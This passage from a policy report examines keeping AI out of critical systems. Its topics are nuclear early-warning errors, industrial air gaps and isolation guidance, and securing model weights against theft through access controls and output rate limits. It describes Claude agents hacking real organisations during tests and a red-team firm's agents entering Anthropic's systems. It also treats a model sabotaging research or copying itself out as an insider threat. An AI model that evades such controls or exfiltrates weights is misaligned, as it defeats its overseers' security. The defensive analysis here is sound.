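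999 ÷ (999 + 10,000) ≈ 9%

Most alarms are false even though the sensor is excellent, because attacks are so rare.

A second sensor with the same rates, such as a radar alongside a satellite, will confirm almost every real attack but only one in 100,000 of the false alarms, provided its errors are independent of the first sensor's. When both sensors raise the alarm, the attack is real more than 99.9% of the time.

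But suppose one AI reads both sensors, and whenever it misreads one, it misreads the other in the same way. Every false alarm then appears twice, so the second alarm adds no information, and the chance of a real attack is still about 9%. An officer who assumes the two alarms are independent would think an attack almost certain.

| Arrangement | Real attacks that trigger every alarm | False alarms that trigger every alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
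|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 999 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 998 | 0.1 | Over 99.9% |
| Two sensors that share one false alarm in 100 | 998 | 100 | 91% |
| Two sensors read by one AI that errs on both together | 999 | 10,000 | 9% |

The AI can cause trouble even if it only occasionally fails on both sensors at once. If one false alarm in a hundred affects both, the chance that a double alarm is false is about 900 times as high as with independent sensors.

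Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the 1979 exercise for a real attack, because realistic exercise data imitate every sensor. That depends on where the AI gets its data. In 1979 officers learned there was no attack by checking the satellites and radars directly, and a model with the same direct access might have detected the mismatch.

The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raised the chance at each check to one in 1,000, a single alarm from the same sensor would be right about 99% of the time. Somebody has to estimate that chance, and a person who follows the politics may do it better than a model trained on sensor readings. But a leader who wrongly believes that war is coming will put too much faith in a false alarm.

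### Whether the person still decides

Critics of current policy argue that a human in the loop is not enough. Lin describes a chain in which AI does everything from processing satellite data to making a confident recommendation, and a national leader then decides. This technically keeps a human in the loop, but the leader would know nothing about an attack except what the AI had supplied. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that AI might speed up events so much that leaders need AI to keep up. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found that governments had still not clearly defined which actions people must oversee.

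Jack Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, argued in an article for the Arms Control Association that leaders may not know that AI has influenced them. An analyst outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) might, for example, use a language model to summarise reports of enemy troop movements, and the summary might reach the president's briefing without being labelled as AI-generated. Keeping AI out of NC3 would not prevent this. Shanahan therefore wants US security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments that support nuclear options.

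Saltini and Pan (2024) argue in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that promises of human control are little more than "an illusion of safety" unless states also limit the probability of an accident. They base their approach on the regulation of civil nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal in 1986 of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. For nuclear command, they suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in 10 million per year. Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, a diagram that traces an initial fault through each safeguard that might stop it.

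An illustrative event tree might start with an AI that invents threat data once every ten years. Backup systems miss one in 100 of these errors. Officers who check the original sensor data miss one in 100 of the errors that remain, and leaders act on one in 100 of the false warnings that reach them. Multiplying these figures gives a risk of one in 10 million per year, which is the suggested limit. If the officers can see only what the AI shows them, they catch none of these errors, and the risk is 100 times higher.

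This method shows how much less effective a safeguard becomes when it depends on AI, but its inputs are hard to estimate because nobody has good data on how often a leader would act on a false warning. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how inadequate a promise of human control is by itself.

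Supporters of advisory use can reply that people can judge a model's advice under the right conditions, one of which is training. Kahn and colleagues conclude that trained military staff can use AI safely and effectively. The cadets' results partly support this, although even they followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, on a task they could check by eye.

Leaders also need time to check the AI's advice. They have more time if they do not plan to launch on warning, and AI that sorts data faster could give them more still. But the benefit would disappear if commanders used the time saved to act faster instead of checking more.

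The most convincing remedy is an independent source of information, because officers can notice that two sources disagree without understanding the model. Advisory use is therefore safest when engineers keep at least one route from the sensors to the officer free of AI, while models help with the rest. On the power grid, a dispatcher could keep a plain display of frequency and power flows beside the model's recommendations and investigate whenever they conflicted. A second AI model would be a weaker substitute unless someone had shown that the two rarely made the same mistake.

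## Whether isolated systems stay isolated

Keeping AI out of a critical system usually depends on a barrier between that system and outside networks. An attacker's AI can use a gap in that barrier, whatever rules the owner has made about AI. Many failures are publicly known, but in most of them somebody had already connected the system to an outside network, often without telling the people responsible for its security. Far fewer known attacks have crossed a real air gap.

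### Air gaps, data diodes and isolation on demand

Owners can separate a control network with a permanent air gap, a data diode, or isolation on demand, in which the network normally stays connected and staff cut the links in an emergency.

Isolation on demand gives the least protection against a surprise attack, because an intruder may get in before anyone cuts the links. A data diode works all the time, but only if it is the sole connection, since commands could bypass it through a forgotten modem elsewhere on the network. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, warns in guidance on isolating vital systems that a badly installed diode can also disrupt the plant. Many programs wait for a reply before they send more data, and a diode cannot deliver one.

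The guidance also distinguishes physical separation from isolation. A physically separate network shares no switches, routers or computers with any other. An isolated network is one that staff have disconnected and that keeps working. A plant that unplugs its internet cable could still fail within hours if its control computers rely on a server in the business office to check passwords or set their clocks.

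### Stuxnet and Davis-Besse

The best-known attack on an isolated system used Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz before researchers discovered it in 2010. The plant's control network had no internet connection, and the software most likely arrived on a USB drive or a contractor's computer. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges broke. Most experts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, which have never confirmed it.

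The air gap made this attack much harder but did not stop it. Without a dependable live connection, the attackers had to write their instructions in advance, which required detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment. Few organisations could have done that in 2010. AI could make such preparation easier, so an air gap may deter fewer attackers in future than it did then.

A much cruder program got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio on 25 January 2003. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and it chose its targets at random. The NRC (2003) found that the owner's firewall would have blocked it, but a consultant had a data line that bypassed the firewall and connected to the corporate network, which was linked to the plant's. The worm came in through that line and flooded the plant network with traffic. Operators lost a display of safety readings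 for almost five hours and the plant's process computer for more than six.

Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, but the plant's computer engineers did not know about it. In February 2002 the NRC had also alerted reactor owners to outside connections that bypassed their defences, but the company's IT staff dealt with that order without telling the engineers what they had done. The company's firewall rule was sound, but the company had no complete list of the connections that bypassed it. A worm that picked addresses at random found the gap, so an AI agent that searched for one deliberately would probably find it too.

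### How connected control networks are

Davis-Besse was not unusual. In May 2011, McGurk, a Department of Homeland Security official, told a U.S. House subcommittee that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, the department had never found a control network that was separate from the company's business network. He said inspectors found 11 direct connections on average, and as many as 250 in extreme cases.

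Recent figures suggest that full isolation is still rare. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reported an analysis by Forescout, which sells network security products. OT devices often shared a segment, or section of a network, with ordinary business equipment. The 13% figure does not necessarily mean that owners have improved isolation since 2011, because McGurk was describing whole companies, and a company can have one isolated segment and many connected ones.

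Owners tend to be more confident than their checks justify. In a 2023 survey by the SANS Institute, a US cybersecurity training organisation, about 80% were confident that their control networks were separate from business networks and the internet. Only 25% collected and compared the remote-access records that could confirm it. Many of the connections began as temporary measures. Companies opened remote access in 2020 so staff could work during the pandemic, and SANS found that many of these arrangements had never returned to tighter control.

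These connections matter because attackers use them. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) surveyed 330 professionals for SANS. In the previous year, 22% of their organisations had a security incident in OT, and half of those incidents involved unauthorised access from outside. Only 17% used no cloud services in their OT or IT networks. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a year later the share reporting incidents had risen to a third, the largest annual increase SANS had recorded.

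Some owners have put controllers directly on the internet. In April 2026 US agencies warned that hackers linked to Iran were exploiting such controllers at water, energy and local government sites. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes falsified data on operators' screens and, in a few cases, disrupted operations and financial losses. An update in July added that the hackers had disabled shutdown and alarm functions, so equipment could become unsafe without anyone being alerted.

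Attacks on water utilities grew that summer. CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Attackers locked operators out of controllers by changing the passwords. Some utilities had to tell customers to boil their water, and some had to run equipment by hand for long periods.

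Attackers most often got in through controllers attached directly to cellular modems, so they had no air gap to defeat. CISA (2026) warned that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed these modems without documenting them, and that routine security scans can miss them. Even utilities with mature security programmes therefore needed to check for them. Greig (2026) reported in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that many of the devices also had default passwords or none.

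Some controllers have a physical switch on the case. The FBI and its partners also told owners to set this switch to "run", which helps prevent remote changes to the program.

### Barriers that held

The Davis-Besse case is also evidence that separation can work. The worm got through the company's outer defences but did not affect the systems that control the reactor and shut it down in an emergency. OODA Loop (2003) quoted the NRC as saying that its rules required safety-related systems to be "isolated or have send-only communication" with other systems. The incident was not a full test of separation, because the reactor was already shut down at the time, as the NRC (2003) noted, and the worm was not designed to attack reactor controls.

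Barriers have also held against deliberate attacks. In the attack on Monterrey's water utility, the intruder's AI identified a route towards the industrial systems, but attempts to use it failed.

A service can stop even when the barrier between its controls and other networks holds. In May 2021 criminals attacked the business network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline for several days as a precaution. A company may have to switch off a system that nobody has attacked if it cannot be sure that the controls are separate, or cannot run them without its business network.

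Christopher found some evidence that mandatory security rules help. Sites subject to them had about as many incidents as other sites but roughly half the financial losses and safety effects. Better separation, larger security budgets or faster detection might each explain part of this difference, but the survey does not show how much each contributed.

### What the published cases leave out

Published cases are a biased sample. A utility has to explain a boil-water notice to its customers, but nobody reports it when an attacker looks for a way into an air-gapped pumping station and gives up. The number of known failures therefore gives little idea of how often air gaps fail, because nobody knows how many have held.

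Many failures also stay hidden. In a 2021 SANS Institute survey, 48% of participants did not know whether they had suffered an incident in the past year, and only 12.5% were confident that they had not. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* cites Dragos's estimate that fewer than 10% of OT networks have any monitoring. In 30% of the incidents Dragos investigated in 2025, the first sign was a hunch that something was wrong, and usually nobody had recorded the data needed to confirm an attack. Isolated plants may be especially hard to judge because outside analysts cannot monitor them, so a lack of recorded incidents could mean either that the air gap worked or that nobody noticed it had failed.

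McGurk's figures avoid part of this problem because they come from inspections rather than reported attacks. But the companies that government inspectors visited may not have been typical, and finding a connection does not show that an attacker got in. A fair test would compare how often attackers reach isolated and connected plants with similar equipment and equally good monitoring. There is strong evidence that many systems are less isolated than their owners believe, but without that comparison, the evidence about how often real isolation fails is weak.

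### CI Fortify

Governments have begun asking owners of critical infrastructure (CI) to prepare to disconnect. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) published advice called CI Fortify in October 2025, and CISA launched a US programme with the same name on 5 May 2026. The US programme is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects regulators, insurers and courts to refer to it after an incident (*CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, 2026).

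In July the Australian agency, CISA and other partners published the detailed guidance on isolation. It has six steps:

1. List the vital systems. The owner identifies the smallest set of systems and networks that can deliver the essential service.
2. Set a target. The owner decides which customers cannot go without, such as military bases and emergency services, and how much power or water they need.
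3. Group the equipment. Engineers sort it by how critical it is and how exposed it is to attack, so that they can put barriers between the groups.
4. Map the connections. The map covers business systems, suppliers' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities. For each link, it records who owns it, what it carries and how long the service could manage without it.
5. Build the separation points. Engineers install places where staff can physically disconnect the vital systems. They also give the control network its own clocks, password checks and backups, so that it no longer borrows them from the office network.
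6. Write a plan and rehearse it. Staff test the isolation of all the vital systems together, because a partial test might miss something that one of them depends on. They keep a copy of the plan on paper.

The plan can work in stages. In the guidance's example, a fictional electricity company first blocks access to the control network for employees at home, then for those in its offices. Next it cuts every link between the control network and its other systems. It then drops the less important links to other control networks, and finally isolates its vital systems completely. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage.

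Owners should be able to run their systems safely in isolation for weeks to months. During that time, staff check regularly that nobody has reconnected the networks by accident or on purpose. Isolation also creates new risks because software goes without patches, outside experts can see less of what is happening, and staff rely more on USB drives to move data. The machines that scan those drives for malicious code may themselves be missing updates.

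Few owners seem ready for this. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of those in SANS's 2026 survey could run their plants by hand for more than 48 hours. That figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because an isolated plant can keep its local automation. But isolation interrupts automatic data exchange with other systems, so staff would have to take over at least some of the work.

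Complete isolation is also impossible for some owners. A water utility with pumping stations across a county may need a telephone company's lines to connect them. The guidance tells such owners to treat those lines as hostile and encrypt everything they send. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), from the US water sector's security information centre, accepts that many utilities cannot isolate every site. CISA (2026) still called physical isolation "the most risk-effective solution" when announcing the guidance. Smaller utilities may struggle to follow the advice alone, and Alger's *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* reports that CISA is reducing some of its services to infrastructure owners.

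### Intruders who are already inside

In CI Fortify, CISA tells owners to plan for a crisis in which telephone, internet and supplier services are unreliable and attackers already have some access to the control network. Disconnecting would then be too late to keep attackers out, but it would cut their live connection, stop the attack from spreading and let engineers rebuild damaged systems without interference.

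Disconnecting does not remove anything the intruder has left behind, and Stuxnet showed that malicious code can run without further instructions. CISA therefore also asks owners to prepare for recovery by keeping documentation and clean backups, and by practising replacing equipment and switching to manual operation. In SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’ to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict*, Duncan Greatwood, head of the security company Xage, argued that isolation is not enough unless owners also control what happens inside the network, because threats often enter through trusted connections long before a crisis. Xage sells products for that purpose, but CISA's own assumption supports his argument.

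AI makes it harder to isolate systems in time. Isolation on demand suits a slow crisis, such as rising tension between two countries, when managers have days to work through the stages. An automated attack might finish before a manager had authorised the first stage. Owners could let software cut the links automatically, but an attacker could then cause a disruptive disconnection just by setting off the alarm.

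CI Fortify prevents dependence on outside AI but does not exclude AI from the control loop. An owner could use a cloud-based AI model every day and still follow the guidance, provided the plant could run without it. A model built into a local controller would keep running throughout the isolation.

### How AI gets in without a network

AI can enter an isolated system through the changes staff have to make to it from time to time, or through their conversations with people outside it.

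One way AI can affect an isolated system is through the code it writes. An engineer might use an AI coding tool in the office to write a new pump program, copy it to a USB drive and install it behind the air gap. Because staff bring the program in deliberately, the air gap doesn't protect against a mistake in it, or against a hidden instruction planted by someone who tampered with the coding tool. The defences against these are reviews, tests and machine-checked proofs.

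Updates from suppliers are harder to check. The owner may not know whether the supplier used AI to write an update, or whether the update adds an AI feature. Refusing all updates would keep new AI out but leave known flaws unfixed. An owner could first install each update on a spare controller and watch how it behaves, though this would not reveal a fault that appears only under rare conditions.

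Contractors' laptops can bring a working AI model into an isolated system. A technician may plug a laptop into a controller to diagnose a fault while an AI assistant on the laptop reads the data and suggests changes. If the laptop also has a mobile connection, it links the isolated network to the internet while it is plugged in. The AI may still work with the connection off, because some language models are small enough to run on a laptop. If the assistant can also send commands, the plant briefly has AI on one of the upper rungs of the ladder, even if its owner has banned AI. The owner can avoid this by keeping a dedicated laptop on site and requiring contractors to use it.

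The operator can be a route too. Suppose someone on a night shift sees an unfamiliar alarm, describes it to a chatbot on a phone and follows the answer. The operator has carried information out of the plant and a recommendation back in, even though no cable connects the chatbot to the plant. Nobody has approved or tested this advisory use. The chatbot has only the operator's description of the problem, and there may be no record that it influenced the decision. Banning phones in the control room would help, but operators who find chatbots useful may look for ways around the ban. An approved adviser on the third or fourth rung, with a record of its advice, might be safer than a ban that people ignore.

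### What an air gap buys

The three kinds of separation differ mainly in how they deal with live connections. None of them stops what people bring in themselves.

| Route | Permanent air gap | Data diode | Isolation on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live commands from outside | Blocked | Blocked, if there is no other link | Blocked once staff cut the links |
| Data leaving over the network | Blocked | Allowed by design | Blocked once staff cut the links |
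| Code and updates that staff install | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| A chatbot's advice to an operator | Not blocked | Not blocked | Not blocked |

Blocking live commands helps more against AI than against human attackers. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a consultant's article, reports CISA's view that AI agents change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. Speed and scale depend on network connections. One program can try thousands of internet-facing controllers in a night, but an attacker needs a separate way into each air-gapped plant, such as a deceived technician or an infected USB drive. Even an imperfect air gap can therefore keep an attack local, which could limit a power grid's losses to one substation instead of a whole region.

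A supplier's update weakens this advantage, because it can carry the same hostile code into many isolated plants at once. Utilities could limit the damage by installing updates at different times or buying controllers from different suppliers.

An air gap also gives little protection where a single hidden instruction could cause the disaster. Owners of such systems need safeguards that work even when their own code is malicious, such as the turbine's spring-loaded bolt.

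## Keeping AI away from stored model weights

Model weights are the hardest critical asset to keep AI away from, because the companies that guard them use AI throughout their work and a model has to run on machines that hold its weights. An exclusion therefore has to let AI run on those machines but prevent any AI from copying the weights, approving access to them or changing the limits on what data can leave the machines.

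### What a thief could do

Running a stolen AI model costs far less than training a leading one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief would also need the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

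A stolen copy would run without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), for example, describes the separate models Anthropic uses to block answers that could help someone make biological weapons. A thief could run the stolen model without them and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer could not monitor the copy, suspend the thief's account or get the weights back. According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked irretrievably by 2024.

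An intruder could also do harm without stealing the weights. Someone able to change them could plant a hidden trigger, and someone who could only send questions to the model could still misuse the model.

### Why the weights sit on connected machines

A server must hold the weights in memory to answer a user, so a company with millions of users keeps many copies on machines that exchange data with the internet, at least indirectly. Some developers also let other organisations run their models. Every copy needs protection because a thief can target the least protected one.

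A data diode that let data in but not out would protect the weights well, but it would also block the model's answers. A full air gap therefore suits only archived models that nobody uses and unreleased models that staff use inside a closed network.

The second kind could include the most dangerous models. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) expect the value of frontier models to come more from research inside the company and less from serving customers. A company could then keep its best model behind an air gap for longer without losing as much revenue, though the protection would still end once the company put the model online.

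A model that serves the public can instead sit behind a gateway that passes users' text in and the model's text out, and offers no command for reading the weights as a file. This blocks the simplest kind of theft, but a flaw in the gateway or the server could still let an intruder through.

### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND gave companies and governments common terms for judging these defences. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from AI companies and governments, and listed 38 ways to steal weights in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking methods, such as exploiting unpatched software or stealing passwords. Others, such as bribing an employee, tampering with equipment before delivery or breaking in with weapons, need no network connection to the weights. The list also includes gaining digital access to air-gapped networks, which Stuxnet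 showed was possible.

The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. They judged eight of the 38 methods probably infeasible for criminals and other less capable attackers, but feasible for states. RAND then defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
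| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storage only on servers; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes copying harder; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on output; four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; constant supervision of visitors and staff; eight independent layers |

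The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also taken the measures for the first three. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault. RAND exempted weights in production use from complete isolation, and said more research was needed before companies could serve users at SL5. It concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

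The experts disagreed most about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best operation. They also disagreed about whether to cut the number of people with access down to the low tens.

RAND's levels are tied to what attackers could do in 2024. If AI gives criminals skills that only states used to have, a system built to SL3 may no longer stop the criminals it was designed to keep out. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, later warned that AI would make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* called for a national effort to reach the top level.

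### A draft of the top-level standard

Thiergart and colleagues published a first draft standard for SL5 in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The contributors include senior security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

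The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It sets out two zones. The outer zone is an air-gapped network for developing, training and using models inside the company, and it can cover several sites joined by encrypted lines. The inner zone is made up of "weight enclaves", the only places where machines have direct access to the most sensitive weights. Each enclave must fit in one facility and contain as little software as possible, and engineers must test and digitally sign every program before it runs there. Two people must approve critical operations. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop theft even if the other defences fail.

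Much of this is still a plan. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features. Current AI chips do not fully meet its requirements. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer's processor for some protections, and the commercial designs do not assume that an attacker can tamper with the hardware. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. Large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

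The draft also does not fully address the threat from AI itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider. They expect defences against state attackers to cover much of this threat, but leave specific measures for later versions.

### What the companies disclose

Anthropic has described its measures in the most detail. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced more than 100 security controls, intended mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. That puts its target closest to RAND's SL3. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and staff computers can run only approved programs. Anthropic also limited the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It called these limits "preliminary" and planned to tighten them until an attacker would find it very hard to remove a model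 unnoticed. The announcement gave no figures for the limits.

OpenAI described similar controls in 2024. More than one person had to approve access to the storage for its research models' weights, and its research network could send data only to listed destinations. If an attacker controls a listed destination, the list fails, but a limit on transfer speed still applies. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to recommend how well the company should protect models with particular dangerous abilities. Outsiders can compare these targets with other companies', but the targets don't show which controls are in place.

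In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models, but gave no details. Companies have a good reason for secrecy, since a precise description would help attackers. Because of this secrecy, the public evidence consists mostly of the companies' own descriptions, although a few outside evaluators now work inside the companies.

### How long a trillion bytes takes to leave

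A limit on outgoing data works because weights are much larger than the text a model produces. Suppose the weights fill a file of one trillion bytes (a terabyte) and the connection can carry one million bytes a second. Copying the file takes:

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

At a tenth of that rate, it takes about 116 days. The table compares these times with how much ordinary text the same connection could carry, assuming about six bytes per English word.

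| Total outgoing limit | Time to copy the weights | Text it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million bytes a second | 2.8 hours | 17 million words a second |
| 1 million bytes a second | 11.6 days | 170,000 words a second |
| 100,000 bytes a second | 116 days | 17,000 words a second |
| 3,200 bytes a second | About 10 years | 530 words a second |

The strictest limit would be enough for a small research team that only exchanged text with an unreleased model, but a popular public service would need a much looser one. The limit also has to apply to the combined output of all the machines. If 100 servers each held a copy and could send a million bytes a second, an intruder could take a different part of the file from each and have the whole file in under three hours.

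The limit gives defenders time, but they still have to notice the theft. If an intruder used only a tenth of the allowance, the transfers might look like normal traffic. RAND notes that most advanced intruders stay hidden for years, so even 116 days might not be long enough. Delay has some value even if nobody notices the theft, because the company may have a better model by the time the thief has the old one, but an old model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous.

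Attackers can also shorten the copying time by storing each number less precisely, which might halve the file size, and so the copying time, with little loss of ability. An intruder who controls the software that enforces the limit could raise it, which is why RAND's SL4 puts the limit in hardware.

Some kinds of theft avoid the limit altogether:

- An employee could carry the file out on a drive.
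- A customer could collect many of the model's answers and train a cheaper imitation on them, a technique called distillation. The answers leave as ordinary traffic.
- Someone could steal the methods used to build the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to reveal some of them.

RAND's experts disagreed about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to combine with legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Each group could be right about a different kind of model. A strict limit causes little disruption when a model has few users, and it greatly slows bulk theft, but a service with millions of users needs a limit so high that it protects much less.

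### AI-written code and AI-found flaws

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. A rule that kept all AI-written code away from weights would force a company to maintain a separate set of programs written by people, which would be realistic only for a small amount of code. RAND recommends that the software with access to weights be simple and rely on as little outside code as possible, mainly to give attackers fewer openings. This would also let people read every line, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Machine-checked proofs could add further assurance.

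A model that reviews its own code may miss the mistakes it made when writing it. Similarly, two people who approve a request for access after reading the same AI-written summary may both be misled, so at least one of them should read the request itself.

AI also finds the flaws in this code. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that this has affected defenders enough for the company to shorten the time before it publishes serious flaws from 90 days to 30. The period for other flaws is now 45 days. A company that kept AI away from its weight-storage software would leave such flaws for attackers. To find them, though, the AI needs only a copy of the software on a machine that holds no valuable weights.

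These two facts make the top rung of the ladder, no AI at any stage, a poor choice for weight storage, but they don't justify giving AI agents access to the weights at run time. The draft SL5 standard keeps agents away from the weights by confining AI-led research experiments to environments outside the enclaves. An agent could write a new training program there. The program would run inside the enclave, without the agent, only after engineers had tested and signed it. The model being trained would also be in the enclave, but it would have no tools for opening files or sending data.

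Some evidence suggests that this boundary is necessary. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked real organisations in three incidents during the company's own tests. None of those incidents is reported to have involved weights, but they show that a developer cannot assume its agents will stay where it expects.

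Defensive AI could still watch traffic at the edge of the enclave and block suspicious transfers, as long as it could not approve transfers or raise the limit. If it made a mistake, or an attacker took it over, it might interrupt the service or miss a theft, but it could not send the weights out. This risk is easier to accept than it would be in a water plant, where cutting an engineer's connection could be dangerous.

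### Cathedral's agents inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security start-up, revealed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. According to Chowdhary, the agents were working under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security, and they got in through third-party sales, human resources and IT software. Cathedral said they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

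Anthropic confirmed that the agents had entered a limited set of systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company shut off the access the same day.

The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security and failing to disclose all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum.

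The case is weak evidence that separating weights from business systems works. Chowdhary describes no attempt to reach the weights, so the barrier around them may not have been tested. The intrusion is stronger evidence that a company cannot protect weights by securing only the machines that hold them. An attacker could use salary details to choose an employee to bribe, and messages or transcripts to learn who has access or how a model works, all without transferring a terabyte of data.

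### Separation that does not rest on encryption

Companies encrypt weights in storage and in transit, and use related mathematics to sign approved programs. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had helped reveal weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A software patch cannot remove the weaknesses because they lie in the underlying mathematics. The two companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the US post-quantum standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. They did not name the vulnerable algorithms.

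Both companies had planned to move their own systems to the newer standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. This will help protect future transfers, but not data that an attacker has already recorded. If a spy copied an encrypted file of weights in 2025 and learned to break the encryption in 2027, the weights might still be useful.

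A second layer of encryption may not solve the problem. The draft SL5 standard requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on each line between sites. This protects against a fault in one supplier's product, but one discovery could defeat both devices if they depend on the same vulnerable mathematics. Thiergart and colleagues had listed the security of long-distance links as an open question even before the December announcement.

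Newer algorithms can also have weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers using Claude Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use, but both show that AI can find weaknesses in mathematics that defenders hoped to rely on.

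Physical separation protects weights by keeping attackers from getting the encrypted file in the first place. Companies can keep the weights of archived and unreleased models in one building with no outside connection and treat encryption as a second barrier. A model that serves the public cannot be isolated this way, so its owner needs hardware limits on outgoing data, close control of every copy, and encryption that it can replace quickly.

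## What exclusion costs

An owner who excludes AI from a control system gives up whatever the AI would have saved, and often must also pay for a barrier to keep it out. The best evidence on savings comes from power grids, where several operators have published results. Most of the measured gains are possible without AI inside the control loop. Many of the largest figures are forecasts or come from companies with an interest in the result.

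### Solar forecasts in Britain

The National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand on Great Britain's grid. Its staff have to predict how much solar power the country will produce over the next few hours and keep other power stations ready in case they are wrong. Traditional forecasts use weather models that update only every few hours, so they can miss passing clouds. Quartz Solar, a machine-learning tool that NESO developed with the non-profit Open Climate Fix, adds live satellite images and revises its forecast every minute.

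For forecasts up to two hours ahead, NESO measured an average error of 650 MW with its 2021 model and 233 MW with the best new model, a 64% reduction. Some of this gain may come from the satellite images rather than from machine learning.

The financial saving is less certain. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* puts it at about £30 million a year. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* (2025) describes the figure as an estimate of avoided imbalance costs, which are the costs of correcting mismatches between supply and demand. NESO says the saving could reach £150 million a year by 2035, but that forecast depends on how much solar power the country builds.

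Quartz Solar could continue under most exclusions, because it works from satellite and weather data, needs no authority to command a generator or breaker, and leaves staff to decide how much reserve to hold. Only a ban that also covered advice to the control room would eliminate the saving. NESO needs a fallback even if it keeps the forecast. NESO's *PV Nowcasting* reports that the forecast was available more than 99.5% of the time, which could still mean up to almost 44 hours a year without it.

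### Faster connection studies

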